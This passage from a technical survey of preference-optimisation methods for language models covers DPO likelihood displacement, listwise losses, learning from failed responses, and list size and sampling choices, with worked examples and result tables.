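*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that for DPO on the pair A and D, the sum is negative when $g_A\cdot g_D>\|g_A\|^2$. This requires D's gradient to be longer than A's and to point in a similar direction, so pushing D down lowers A by more than pushing A up raises it.

When a loss for lists pushes down a good runner-up, it can lower the best response as well. Suppose that the best response, A, has $\|g_A\|^2=1$, and that the inner product of its gradient with that of B, a similar but longer answer, is 1.5, while those with C and D are 1. The one-against-rest loss, which pushes B down, changes A by $0.75-0.25\times3.5=-0.125$, while MPO, which pushes B up, changes it by +0.125.

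Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall *likelihood displacement* and predict it with a similar quantity, the CHES score. To compute it, they sum the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models with DPO on separate groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. An earlier explanation, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often the longer one, which fits the condition on the gradients.

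A second cause is the "squeezing effect", which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits to Ren and Sutherland. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step on the softmax inputs pushes down only the third. The step raises the other two inputs in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, so the first rises ten times as much as the second. After normalisation, the first token is more likely and the second is less likely, although the loss did not target the second. If the second token were preferred, its own upward push would outweigh this effect. But once two responses diverge, the model predicts their later tokens in different contexts, and the pushes no longer offset each other neatly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces the effect to rejected responses that are already easy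 to reject, because DPO doesn't shrink their gradients enough.

Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. As *From r to Q* (2024) points out, the average score of responses drawn from the reference policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s(x,y)]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is negative as soon as the model has changed. Even NCA's targets in the shared example average −0.28. This alone doesn't require the preferred responses to fall. But developers often fine-tune the reference policy on those same responses before DPO, so they resemble samples from it, and then their average score has to fall too. In the paper's experiment on summaries, preferred responses fell after such fine-tuning and stayed above zero without it. Chen and colleagues had prepared their 8×7B model this way but not their 7B model, which may help explain why DPO lowered the average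 of only the larger one.

### When the fall matters

When training lowers the probability of a preferred response, the harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained, which is harmless. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

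The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training on lists sampled from one model carries the same risk, since several responses may be good in much the same way.

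In ordinary chat training, the fall in likelihood often does no harm. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. In a Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but many responses contained a token whose log-probability had fallen by about 10. A few such tokens can greatly lower the likelihood of a whole response while the model still writes nearly the same kind of text. The fall is more likely to do harm in mathematics and programming, because the preferred response is often a correct solution and few alternatives are equally good. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for reasoning and suggest that DPO may be better for general instructions, where the preferred response is merely the better of two.

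### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to add a fine-tuning term that pushes the preferred response up. A variant called DPOP adds a penalty to keep its likelihood from falling. Im and colleagues instead penalise any change in the total probability of the two responses:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

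where the bars mark probabilities normalised for length. If both responses fall, the penalty pushes both back up, while the DPO term still separates them. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with this method, N-DPO, and with the alternatives. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with fine-tuning term | DPOP | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
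| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 9.9 |

The two remedies that only support the preferred response did worse than plain DPO on all three models, probably because other, often weaker, models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, and imitating them makes a strong model worse. N-DPO did better than DPO on all three. On Llama, the relative gain was 15 per cent, though Im and colleagues put it at more than 20. N-DPO also raised Llama's average on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.0 points, whereas DPO lowered it by 3.3.

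Another approach is to weaken the push on the rejected response. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that handle images, multiplies the rejected response's score by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that shrinks once the gap between the scores exceeds a target. If the preferred score is 0.5, the rejected score −2 and the target gap 1, the coefficient is 0.25, so the downward push on the rejected response is a quarter of the upward push on the preferred one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* uses a similar coefficient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead of the loss, to slow movement in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

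Guo, Li and Chen (2025) fix the level of the scores by including unsampled responses in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They show that DPO's loss splits into two parts. The first pushes each response up or down according to how often it wins. The second keeps the scores close together and needs no labels. The second part would fix the level if it covered every possible text, but DPO computes it only for the labelled pair. Their method, PRO, treats all unsampled texts as one extra response, whose probability is one minus the total of the others. Long responses have such small probabilities that this extra response keeps a probability near 1 and a score near 0, which gives the relative loss a fixed point.

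The penalty in the original objective also matters. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that DPO's loss also fits a faulty version of that objective, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it, the solution to the faulty version cuts every dataset response to at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. DPO's loss allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Their own loss, SquaredPO, replaces the log-ratio in the score with the log-ratio divided by the ratio. The score then drops more steeply as a response becomes less likely, so the same gap in scores requires a smaller change in probability. To open a gap of 4 at $\beta=1$ by lowering only the rejected response's probability, DPO has to cut it to 2 per cent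 of its original value, and SquaredPO to 30 per cent.

Changing the data may work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a fine-tuning term did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but uses them only for supervised fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, this outperformed DPO with a likelihood term on all pairs.

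### Update weights of all the losses

The table gives the weights at the start of training, with all scores at zero. The signs and the ratios within a row matter more than the sizes, because multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. The reward temperature is 0.5 unless the row gives a different value. The LiPO-λ row assumes that the model already ranks the responses correctly, the RDRO row treats A and B as good with $\alpha=0.5$, and the QRPO row treats the four rewards as quantiles.

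| Kind | Loss | A (1.0) | B (0.8) | C (0.3) | D (0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | DPO, A and D | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| One against rest | One-against-rest; RCPO with Mallows model, up to a factor | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One against rest | DMPO | +0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Set against rest | MPO; Mult-DPO divided by 2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Set against rest | W-MPO, absolute deviation | +0.28 | +0.23 | −0.21 | −0.29 |
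| Partial ranking | RCPO with Plackett–Luce, top two | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Full ranking | ListMLE | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Full ranking | GraphDPO | +0.25 | +0.14 | −0.03 | −0.36 |
| Full ranking | All pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Full ranking | LiPO-λ | +0.52 | +0.06 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| Full ranking | NeuralNDCG, smoothing temperature 1 | +0.15 | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
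| Reward matching | InfoNCA; forward LPO | +0.24 | +0.08 | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| Reward matching | Reverse LPO | +0.24 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Reward matching | GRPO, temperature 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.17 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Reward matching | GVPO, temperature 1 | +0.48 | +0.28 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Relative, no target | LIRE, raw rewards | +0.12 | +0.07 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Per response | Fine-tuning on the best response | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
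| Per response | Reward-weighted likelihood | +0.49 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Per response | NCA | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Per response | RDRO | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Per response | QRPO | +0.92 | +0.52 | −0.48 | −1.08 |

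## What failed responses add to training on successes

Training on good responses alone is a simple way to avoid the fall in likelihood. With pass-or-fail rewards, many developers sample several responses, discard the failures and fine-tune on the rest. Whether the discarded failures would have added information depends on the kind of reward and on how close training comes to its ideal solution.

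### What training on successes achieves

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this method *success conditioning*. Let $Q(y)$ be a response's success rate, the probability that it passes. A deterministic checker gives each response a rate of 0 or 1, while a user's thumbs-up or a noisy judge gives rates in between. If $V_0$ is the average success rate of the reference policy, then with unlimited data fine-tuning on the successes leads, by Bayes' rule, to

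$$\pi_+(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(y)}{V_0}.$$

Exact success conditioning raises the average success rate by $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/V_0$, where the variance is over responses from the reference policy. A variance is never negative, so conditioning can't lower the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. After success conditioning, it chooses them 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time respectively, which closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy.

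Russo also proves that $\pi_+$ is the best policy within a certain distance of the reference policy, and that this distance (the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1)^2$) equals the relative improvement. A developer can therefore estimate the improvement from how far the model has moved, without sampling and scoring new responses.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, repeating the procedure converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy could take. But convergence can be slow. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better option by 1.02, so the policy needs about 110 rounds to choose it 90 per cent of the time.

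### Adding a contrastive term

Sarangi and Sinha ask when failures improve on this. They pair a random success $y_+$ with a random failure $y_-$ from the reference policy and combine two terms. With $\beta=1$ in the implicit score, the loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\;\delta-(s_+-s_-)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x).$$

The first term is a *hinge loss*. It gives the success a weight of +1 and the failure a weight of −1 until the gap between their scores reaches the margin $\delta$, and then both weights drop to zero. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the success, with weight $\lambda$. A second version of the loss replaces the scores in the hinge with log-probabilities, which removes the reference policy.

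Suppose the reference policy writes the better of two responses with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2, and their success rates are 0.9 and 0.6. The average success rate is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=0.840$. Success conditioning raises the better response's probability to $0.72/0.84=0.857$, and the new average success rate is, coincidentally, also 0.857.

Success is partly luck, so some pairs favour the worse response. The better response succeeded and the worse one failed in 43 per cent of all pairs, the reverse happened in 7 per cent, and in the rest both attempts are the same response. With $\lambda=0$, the correct pairs outweigh the misleading ones until the gap reaches the margin $\delta$. Beyond that, the correct pairs stop widening the gap while the misleading ones still narrow it, so it settles at exactly $\delta$.

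Without the reference policy, a margin of $\ln 2$ therefore makes the better response twice as likely as the worse one. The better response was already four times as likely before training, so training makes the model worse. With the reference policy, training adds the same kind of margin to the existing gap.

| Training | Margin | Probability of the better response | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
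| None | | 0.800 | 0.840 |
| Successes only | | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Contrast only, no reference | $\ln 2$ | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Contrast only, with reference | $\ln 1.2$ | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Contrast only, with reference | $\ln 3$ | 0.923 | 0.877 |
| Combined, $\lambda=5$, either version | $\ln 13$ or more | 0.929 | 0.879 |

Sarangi and Sinha prove that the version with the reference policy never does worse than that policy at any setting. Beating success conditioning requires a large enough margin. With two responses, the margin must exceed the log of the ratio of their success rates, here $\ln 1.5$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Without the reference policy, the threshold in this example is $\ln 6$.

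For any number of responses, once $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are both large enough, the two versions have the same solution. If every response has some chance of success, the proof gives its advantage over success conditioning as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\lambda\,V_0(1-V_0)}.$$

In the example, the variance is 0.0144, so the advantage is 0.021 at $\lambda=5$ but only 0.002 at $\lambda=50$. "Large enough" is therefore a minimum, and raising $\lambda$ far above it removes most of the advantage.

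The combined solution is again the best policy within a certain distance of the reference policy, but the distance is larger. In this regime, the failures let training take a bigger step in the same direction. Three rounds of success conditioning, with fresh samples each time, would also bring the average to 0.879.

Including the reference policy helps if it already gives better responses higher probabilities, but hurts if it ranks them in the wrong order. When the starting probabilities in the example are swapped and the margin is $\ln 3$, pure contrast reaches 0.825 without the reference policy and 0.729 with it.

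Sarangi and Sinha extend the analysis to DPO, whose loss is a smooth version of the hinge with no margin. On the same success–failure pairs, plain DPO would multiply each response's reference probability by $(Q/(1-Q))^{1/\beta}$. In the example, this beats success conditioning when $\beta$ is below about 4.4, and at $\beta=0.1$ it gives almost all the probability to the better response. The lack of a margin should therefore do little harm at the usual settings if training reaches the ideal solution.

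### When the advantage disappears

In theory, failed responses add nothing when a deterministic checker grades whole responses. Every successful response then has a success rate of 1, so success conditioning removes all the failures, keeps the successes in their original proportions and reaches an average success rate of 1. Sarangi and Sinha show that both combined losses have exactly the same solution in this case, for any positive $\lambda$ and any finite margin. If failures help in mathematics or programming, the cause must be something the theory leaves out, such as small samples, shared parameters or training that stops early.

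The guarantee also fails in multi-step problems when the loss compares actions one step at a time. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or take a detour to a second choice between an option that always succeeds and one that always fails. Before training, the agent takes each route equally often, and after the detour it picks the right option only 10 per cent of the time.

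Training on successes corrects the second choice completely, which makes the detour the better route. But the training data come from the untrained agent, which usually failed when it took the detour. Success conditioning therefore takes the detour 10 per cent of the time and succeeds in 91.0 per cent of attempts. Adding a contrastive term with a large margin makes the detour rarer, and if its share falls to 5 per cent, the success rate drops to 90.5 per cent. Sarangi and Sinha's full construction adds a second starting point where small margins lower the success rate, so success conditioning outperforms the contrastive method at every finite setting.

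All these results concern pairs. They should carry over to lists if a developer averages the loss over every pair of a success and a failure in the list, because each pair is still a random success with a random failure. A similar pattern is plausible for losses such as MPO, which put all the failures into one softmax, but the theorems don't cover them.

### A test on document retrieval

Sarangi and Sinha tested the combined losses on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million passages. BART-large, a small language model, finds passages by generating short texts that identify them. A second model grades the passages, and its grades serve as success rates, which makes the rewards uncertain, as the theory requires.

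The experiments started from an early, a middle and a final checkpoint of the same retrieval model. They tested each version of the hinge loss with 45 combinations of margin and likelihood weight, using three random seeds. The table gives the average reward of identifiers sampled from the model. For the middle checkpoint, it also gives the average reward of the list returned by a search for the model's most probable identifiers.

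| Method | Sampled reward, early | Sampled reward, final | Returned list, middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.438 |
| Successes only | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.417 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 | 0.474 |
| DPO with success likelihood | 0.527 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Hinge and likelihood, no reference | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.476 |
| Hinge and likelihood, with reference | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.486 |

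The combined hinge losses beat success-only training on both measures. The hinge rows show the best of the 45 settings, so tuning may explain part of the lead, but the standard errors are only about 0.001. Sampled reward improved mainly at high margins and high likelihood weights, in line with the theory.

At the early checkpoint, DPO lowered the sampled reward from 0.530 to 0.490, which contradicts the theory that DPO's ideal solution can't be worse than the reference policy. Adding the success likelihood only brought the reward back to 0.527. A possible cause of the drop is that relative losses allow likelihood to fall.

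DPO still improved the returned list, while success-only training made it worse. The returned list depends mostly on which identifiers rank highest, whereas sampled reward depends on how much probability the good identifiers have. Sarangi and Sinha's theory also separates these two goals. In the two-response case, pure contrast without the reference policy lowered the success rate to 0.800 but still ranked the better response first.

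They also report that the reference policy helped more at the final checkpoint than at the early one, as they predicted for a model that ranks responses better. The evidence is weak because the differences are close to the size of the errors. The reference policy's advantage in sampled reward was 0.001 at the early checkpoint, 0.004 at the middle one and 0.002 at the final one.

### The case for following winners

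Even when failures are informative, using them can be impractical. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, which is easy for a text prompt but difficult for an agent working on a live service or investigating a security incident. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) proposes training such agents only on their best attempts.

One method adapts the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique from the 1990s that samples candidates, keeps the best and fits the next sampling distribution to them. It stores recent attempts in a buffer, draws small batches from it, and raises the likelihood of the top few in each batch. If it keeps the best three of six, an attempt that beats three quarters of a large buffer is kept about 90 per cent of the time when drawn, a middling one half the time, and one that beats only a quarter about 10 per cent of the time. This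 gradual selection makes one lucky attempt less likely to dominate training.

The method matched GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on Search-R1, which trains models to answer questions with a search engine. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. Both GRPO and PPO also learn from failures, so making failed responses less likely can't be essential for these tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failures, because the method also reuses old attempts. And since it keeps a fixed number of attempts from every batch, it may imitate some failures when successes are scarce.

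### Training on failures alone

Several experiments in mathematical reasoning found the opposite. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight new responses per problem and checking them automatically. One run only raised the probability of correct responses, and another only lowered the probability of incorrect ones.

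With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on successes improved single-attempt accuracy, but with more than eight attempts per problem the model solved fewer problems than before training. Training on failures improved single-attempt accuracy by a comparable amount and kept the model at or above its starting level for up to 256 attempts. When Qwen3-4B was trained on failures, it reached 94.0 per cent with one attempt and 98.0 per cent with 64, almost the same as with GRPO (93.9 and 98.2). Training it on successes brought no improvement.

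Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens to responses that nobody sampled. Suppose the next token can be "6", which is wrong, or "7" or "2", which both lead to correct solutions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model samples "7" and training rewards it, the softmax inputs change in proportion to these numbers:

| Sampled token | "6" (wrong) | "7" (correct) | "2" (correct) |
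|---|---|---|---|
| "7", rewarded | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| "6", penalised | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

When two paths are correct, rewarding one makes the other less likely, whereas penalising a wrong token makes both more likely. The squeezing effect is weaker here because the failed responses come from the model itself, so they seldom contain rare tokens, and the update to a rare token is small.

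This doesn't contradict the theory for deterministic checkers. Ideal success conditioning would preserve the variety of correct solutions by keeping them all in their original proportions. But with eight responses per problem, training uses only a few of the correct solutions and shifts probability to them from the rest.

Adding failures to the training data does not reliably solve this problem either. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model with GRPO to write proofs in the formal language Lean, which checks them automatically. GRPO used both successes and failures, with 32 attempts per theorem, yet the trained model did worse than the original when each had hundreds of attempts. Training had raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but had almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

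Their remedy reduces GRPO's reward for a correct proof by up to about a quarter, depending on how likely the proof already is, and leaves the reward for failures at zero. Over one pass through 9,600 theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. With the new reward, a stronger KL penalty and two updates per batch, GRPO solved 8,065. The same penalty and number of updates without the new reward gave 8,008, so much of the gain came from the penalty and updates.

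### Lists without a success

Failures matter most when a list contains nothing else, because neither success-only training nor a relative loss can learn from it. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns from such lists by adding an imaginary response with the maximum reward before computing GRPO's advantages. The real responses all fall below the new average, so each gets a negative weight. In a list with one success out of eight, the added response lowers the success's advantage from 2.47 to 1.76 and each failure's from −0.35 to −0.50. The weights of the real responses no longer sum to zero, so this is not a relative loss.

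The simpler option is to give all successes one fixed advantage, such as +0.1, and all failures another, such as −1. Nan and colleagues found that this could make training collapse, because when most responses fail, nothing limits how strongly the loss lowers the probabilities of failed responses in total. The table gives the methods' results, in per cent, on three sets of mathematics problems. It includes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards lists in which all the rewards are equal.

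| Method | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AMC, 1 attempt | AMC, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.2 | 95.2 | 59.9 | 95.0 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| DAPO | 76.0 | 95.9 | 59.7 | 97.5 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Fixed advantages | 75.9 | 96.3 | 62.1 | 100.0 | 9.3 | 50.0 |
| NGRPO | 76.7 | 96.5 | 61.7 | 100.0 | 10.9 | 60.0 |

NGRPO beat GRPO on every measure, but by small amounts. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, its lead with 256 attempts was two problems. NGRPO also limits how far each update can lower a failure's probability, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the all-failed lists alone.

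### Which failures are worth using

A failure is more informative than a success when the checker can prove that a response is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that fails a test has a fault, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats passing responses as unlabelled and only lowers the probability of proven failures. It scales each update by the share of the list that passed, so a list in which nearly everything failed has little effect. On programming, logic and mathematics problems with such incomplete checks, this method was more likely than the baselines to find a correct answer within several attempts.

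The kind of mistake also affects how much a model learns. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports a critical phase of training in which one more negative example can raise accuracy ten times as much as one more positive example. Near misses were especially useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this idea by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, for use as training data.

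A near miss contains many correct steps, and penalizing the whole response makes those steps less likely too. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter base model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers produced a model that scored about 32 percentage points higher on the AIME 2024 problems than the standard instruction-tuned version. Imitating the same number of correct solutions worked only 5 to 10 per cent better. The solutions came from R1, a much stronger model, so the result is weaker evidence about a model's own failures, but it suggests that a wrong final answer is a poor reason to discourage every step that led to it.

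## Building the list: size, sampling, label noise and cost

Near-miss responses are useful for training, but they are also the hardest for judges to rank. What a model can learn with a given loss therefore depends on which responses are in the list and how reliable their labels are.

### More responses per prompt

Sampling more responses usually improves the best one and provides more rejected responses to compare it with. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of four responses is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of ten 1.54. Each additional response therefore improves the best one by less as the list grows.

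Jin and colleagues measured both effects together. They sampled 4, 6, 8 or 10 responses per prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used the one-against-rest loss to set the best response against all the others. Longer lists gave better models, with diminishing returns. They suggest that longer lists contain more *hard negatives*, rejected responses that are difficult to tell from the preferred one. But longer lists also tend to have a better top response, which could produce the same results. The extra rejected responses also add little to the loss's total downward push on rejected responses, which at the start of training grows only from 0.75 with four responses to 0.90 with ten.

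Chen and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the highest-rated UltraFeedback response in every list and changing only the number of others:

| Loss and benchmark | 2 responses | 3 responses | 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-Bench (out of 100) | 73.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-Bench (out of 100) | 73.2 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
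| Average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 83.5 |

The extra responses seem to help, though MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Part of NCA's gain may come from its targets. At a very low reward temperature, the best response's target score is close to $\log K$, which doubles from 0.69 with two responses to 1.39 with four.

In the LiPO experiments, Liu, Qin and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using lists of two to eight responses. Most losses did better with more than two responses per list, but only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew. Its pair weights may explain this. Longer lists contain more pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality, and LiPO-λ gives these pairs little weight, while ListMLE and the all-pairs loss still enforce their order. The comparison may somewhat favour LiPO-λ, because Liu, Qin and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint with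 the same reward model that labelled the responses.

Zhao, Wang and Yin repeated the test with six losses on Qwen2-0.5B. Their lists always included the best and the worst of the available responses, so longer lists added only responses of intermediate quality. The table gives win rates (%) over the starting model, as judged by a reward model.

| Loss | 2 responses | 4 responses | 6 responses | 8 responses |
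|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60.8 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| All pairs, hinge loss | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| ListMLE | 60.1 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| LiPO-λ | 60.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| ApproxNDCG | 59.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| NeuralNDCG | 61.9 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 64.3 |

LiPO-λ again improved at every step, as did NeuralNDCG, but LiPO-λ gained only 1.4 points in total. With 1,968 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so most differences between four and eight responses could be noise. When Zhao, Wang and Yin halved $\beta$ to 0.05, LiPO-λ peaked at six responses. In both studies, lists of more than two responses usually helped, but it is less certain that LiPO-λ has a special advantage with long lists.

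Longer lists from a single model also become repetitive. *DCRM* (2025), a study of preference-pair selection, chose one pair per prompt from a pool of responses. Enlarging the pool from five to eight raised the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only from 22.4 to 23.4 per cent. The paper suggests that the gain was small because a single source model supplies limited variety.

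With a pass/fail checker, list length also matters because a relative loss needs at least one success and one failure. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, a list of two contains both outcomes 18 per cent of the time, a list of four 34 per cent and a list of eight 57 per cent. Long lists are therefore most useful on problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

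### Hard negatives and sampling temperature

Jin and colleagues also tested which rejected responses are most useful. They trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with DPO on the school problems of GSM8K, always using a correct solution as the preferred response. The rejected response was one of four kinds, from easiest to hardest:

1. a response to an unrelated prompt from UltraFeedback
2. a response to a different GSM8K problem
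3. a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at temperature 1
4. a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

The *sampling temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At a low temperature, it mostly picks its most probable tokens, so its wrong solutions tend to be more plausible. The harder the rejected responses were to distinguish from correct ones, the more accurate the trained model became. DPO's weights help explain this. A model can tell a correct solution from an unrelated text by topic alone, so the gap between their scores widens quickly and the weights shrink before the model has learned much about arithmetic.

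Lowering the temperature also helped on general instructions, but only down to about 1.0 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.9 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Below those temperatures, performance fell because the responses to a prompt became too similar for the reward model to separate. These thresholds come from training on pairs. For the main LarPO runs, which used ten responses per prompt, Jin and colleagues chose 0.8 for the same Mistral model. A lower temperature may work when the list is longer because the best and worst responses still differ even if most of the others are alike.

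The sampling temperature also affects whether the list contains a good response. On GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, a single attempt was most often correct at low temperatures, but with more than about ten attempts, higher temperatures were more likely to produce at least one correct answer.

Hard negatives are safest when a checker has shown them to be wrong. In a list of chat responses, the hardest negative is often the second-best answer. *HPS* (2025) gives more weight to rejected responses with higher rewards, so in the shared example it would lower B's probability the most. That makes sense if B is harmful or wrong despite its high reward, but not if it is nearly as good as A. Training against a rejected response that is similar to the preferred one can also make the preferred one less likely, as Razin and colleagues found in their experiment on refusals.

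*Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the target answer from supervised fine-tuning as the preferred response. It samples many responses from the model and uses only those that differ most from that answer as rejected responses. These negatives are easier to tell apart from the preferred response, but training is less likely to penalise a good response. The method needs no preference labels.

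Very bad responses may not be worth including either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that DPO worked best when the rejected response's reward was about two standard deviations below the mean. It recommends taking the best of all $n$ samples as the preferred response but the worst of only five as the rejected one, however large $n$ is. This rule is approximate, since the worst of five normally distributed rewards averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Very bad responses could be a problem for ListMLE, which pushes hardest on the worst response in the list.

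### Varied negatives and varied positives

Zhao, Wang and Yin compared three ways of making DPO pairs from eight responses. One used only the best and the worst, another paired the best with each of the other seven, and the last used all 28 pairs. With Mistral-7B, the win rate against the starting model, averaged over four evaluations, was 67.4 per cent for the single pair, 79.2 for the seven pairs and 78.3 for all 28. They conclude that varied negatives matter more than varied positives.

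The comparison supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Adding six rejected responses helped a lot, and also using the other responses as positives brought no further gain. But no run varied the preferred response while keeping a single rejected one. With the smaller Qwen model, training on all 28 pairs beat training on the seven pairs according to both reward models (63.8 to 60.3 and 60.5 to 58.3), though not on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench.

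*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits DPO, and that the choice of rejected ones often matters less. With $\beta=1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference policy, DPO's ideal solution is the distribution of the preferred responses. The paper also cites experiments in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

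The two findings are compatible if the number of rejected responses matters more than which one a developer picks. In Zhao, Wang and Yin's experiment, the runs with seven pairs trained on all eight responses, while the single-pair run trained on two. Part of the benefit they attribute to variety may therefore come from training on four times as much text.

### Keeping responses from earlier rounds

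LarPO trains in rounds, and each round samples new responses from the current model. Developers can make the list longer with little extra computation by keeping responses from earlier rounds. Jin and colleagues tested this with DPO on Gemma 2, sampling two responses per prompt in each of three rounds and pairing the best available response with the worst. By the last round, keeping every response gave six to choose from instead of two. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by Llama-3-70B.

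| Responses used | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.03 | 48.38 |
| Current round | 55.06 | 66.56 |
| Current and previous round | 55.62 | 70.92 |
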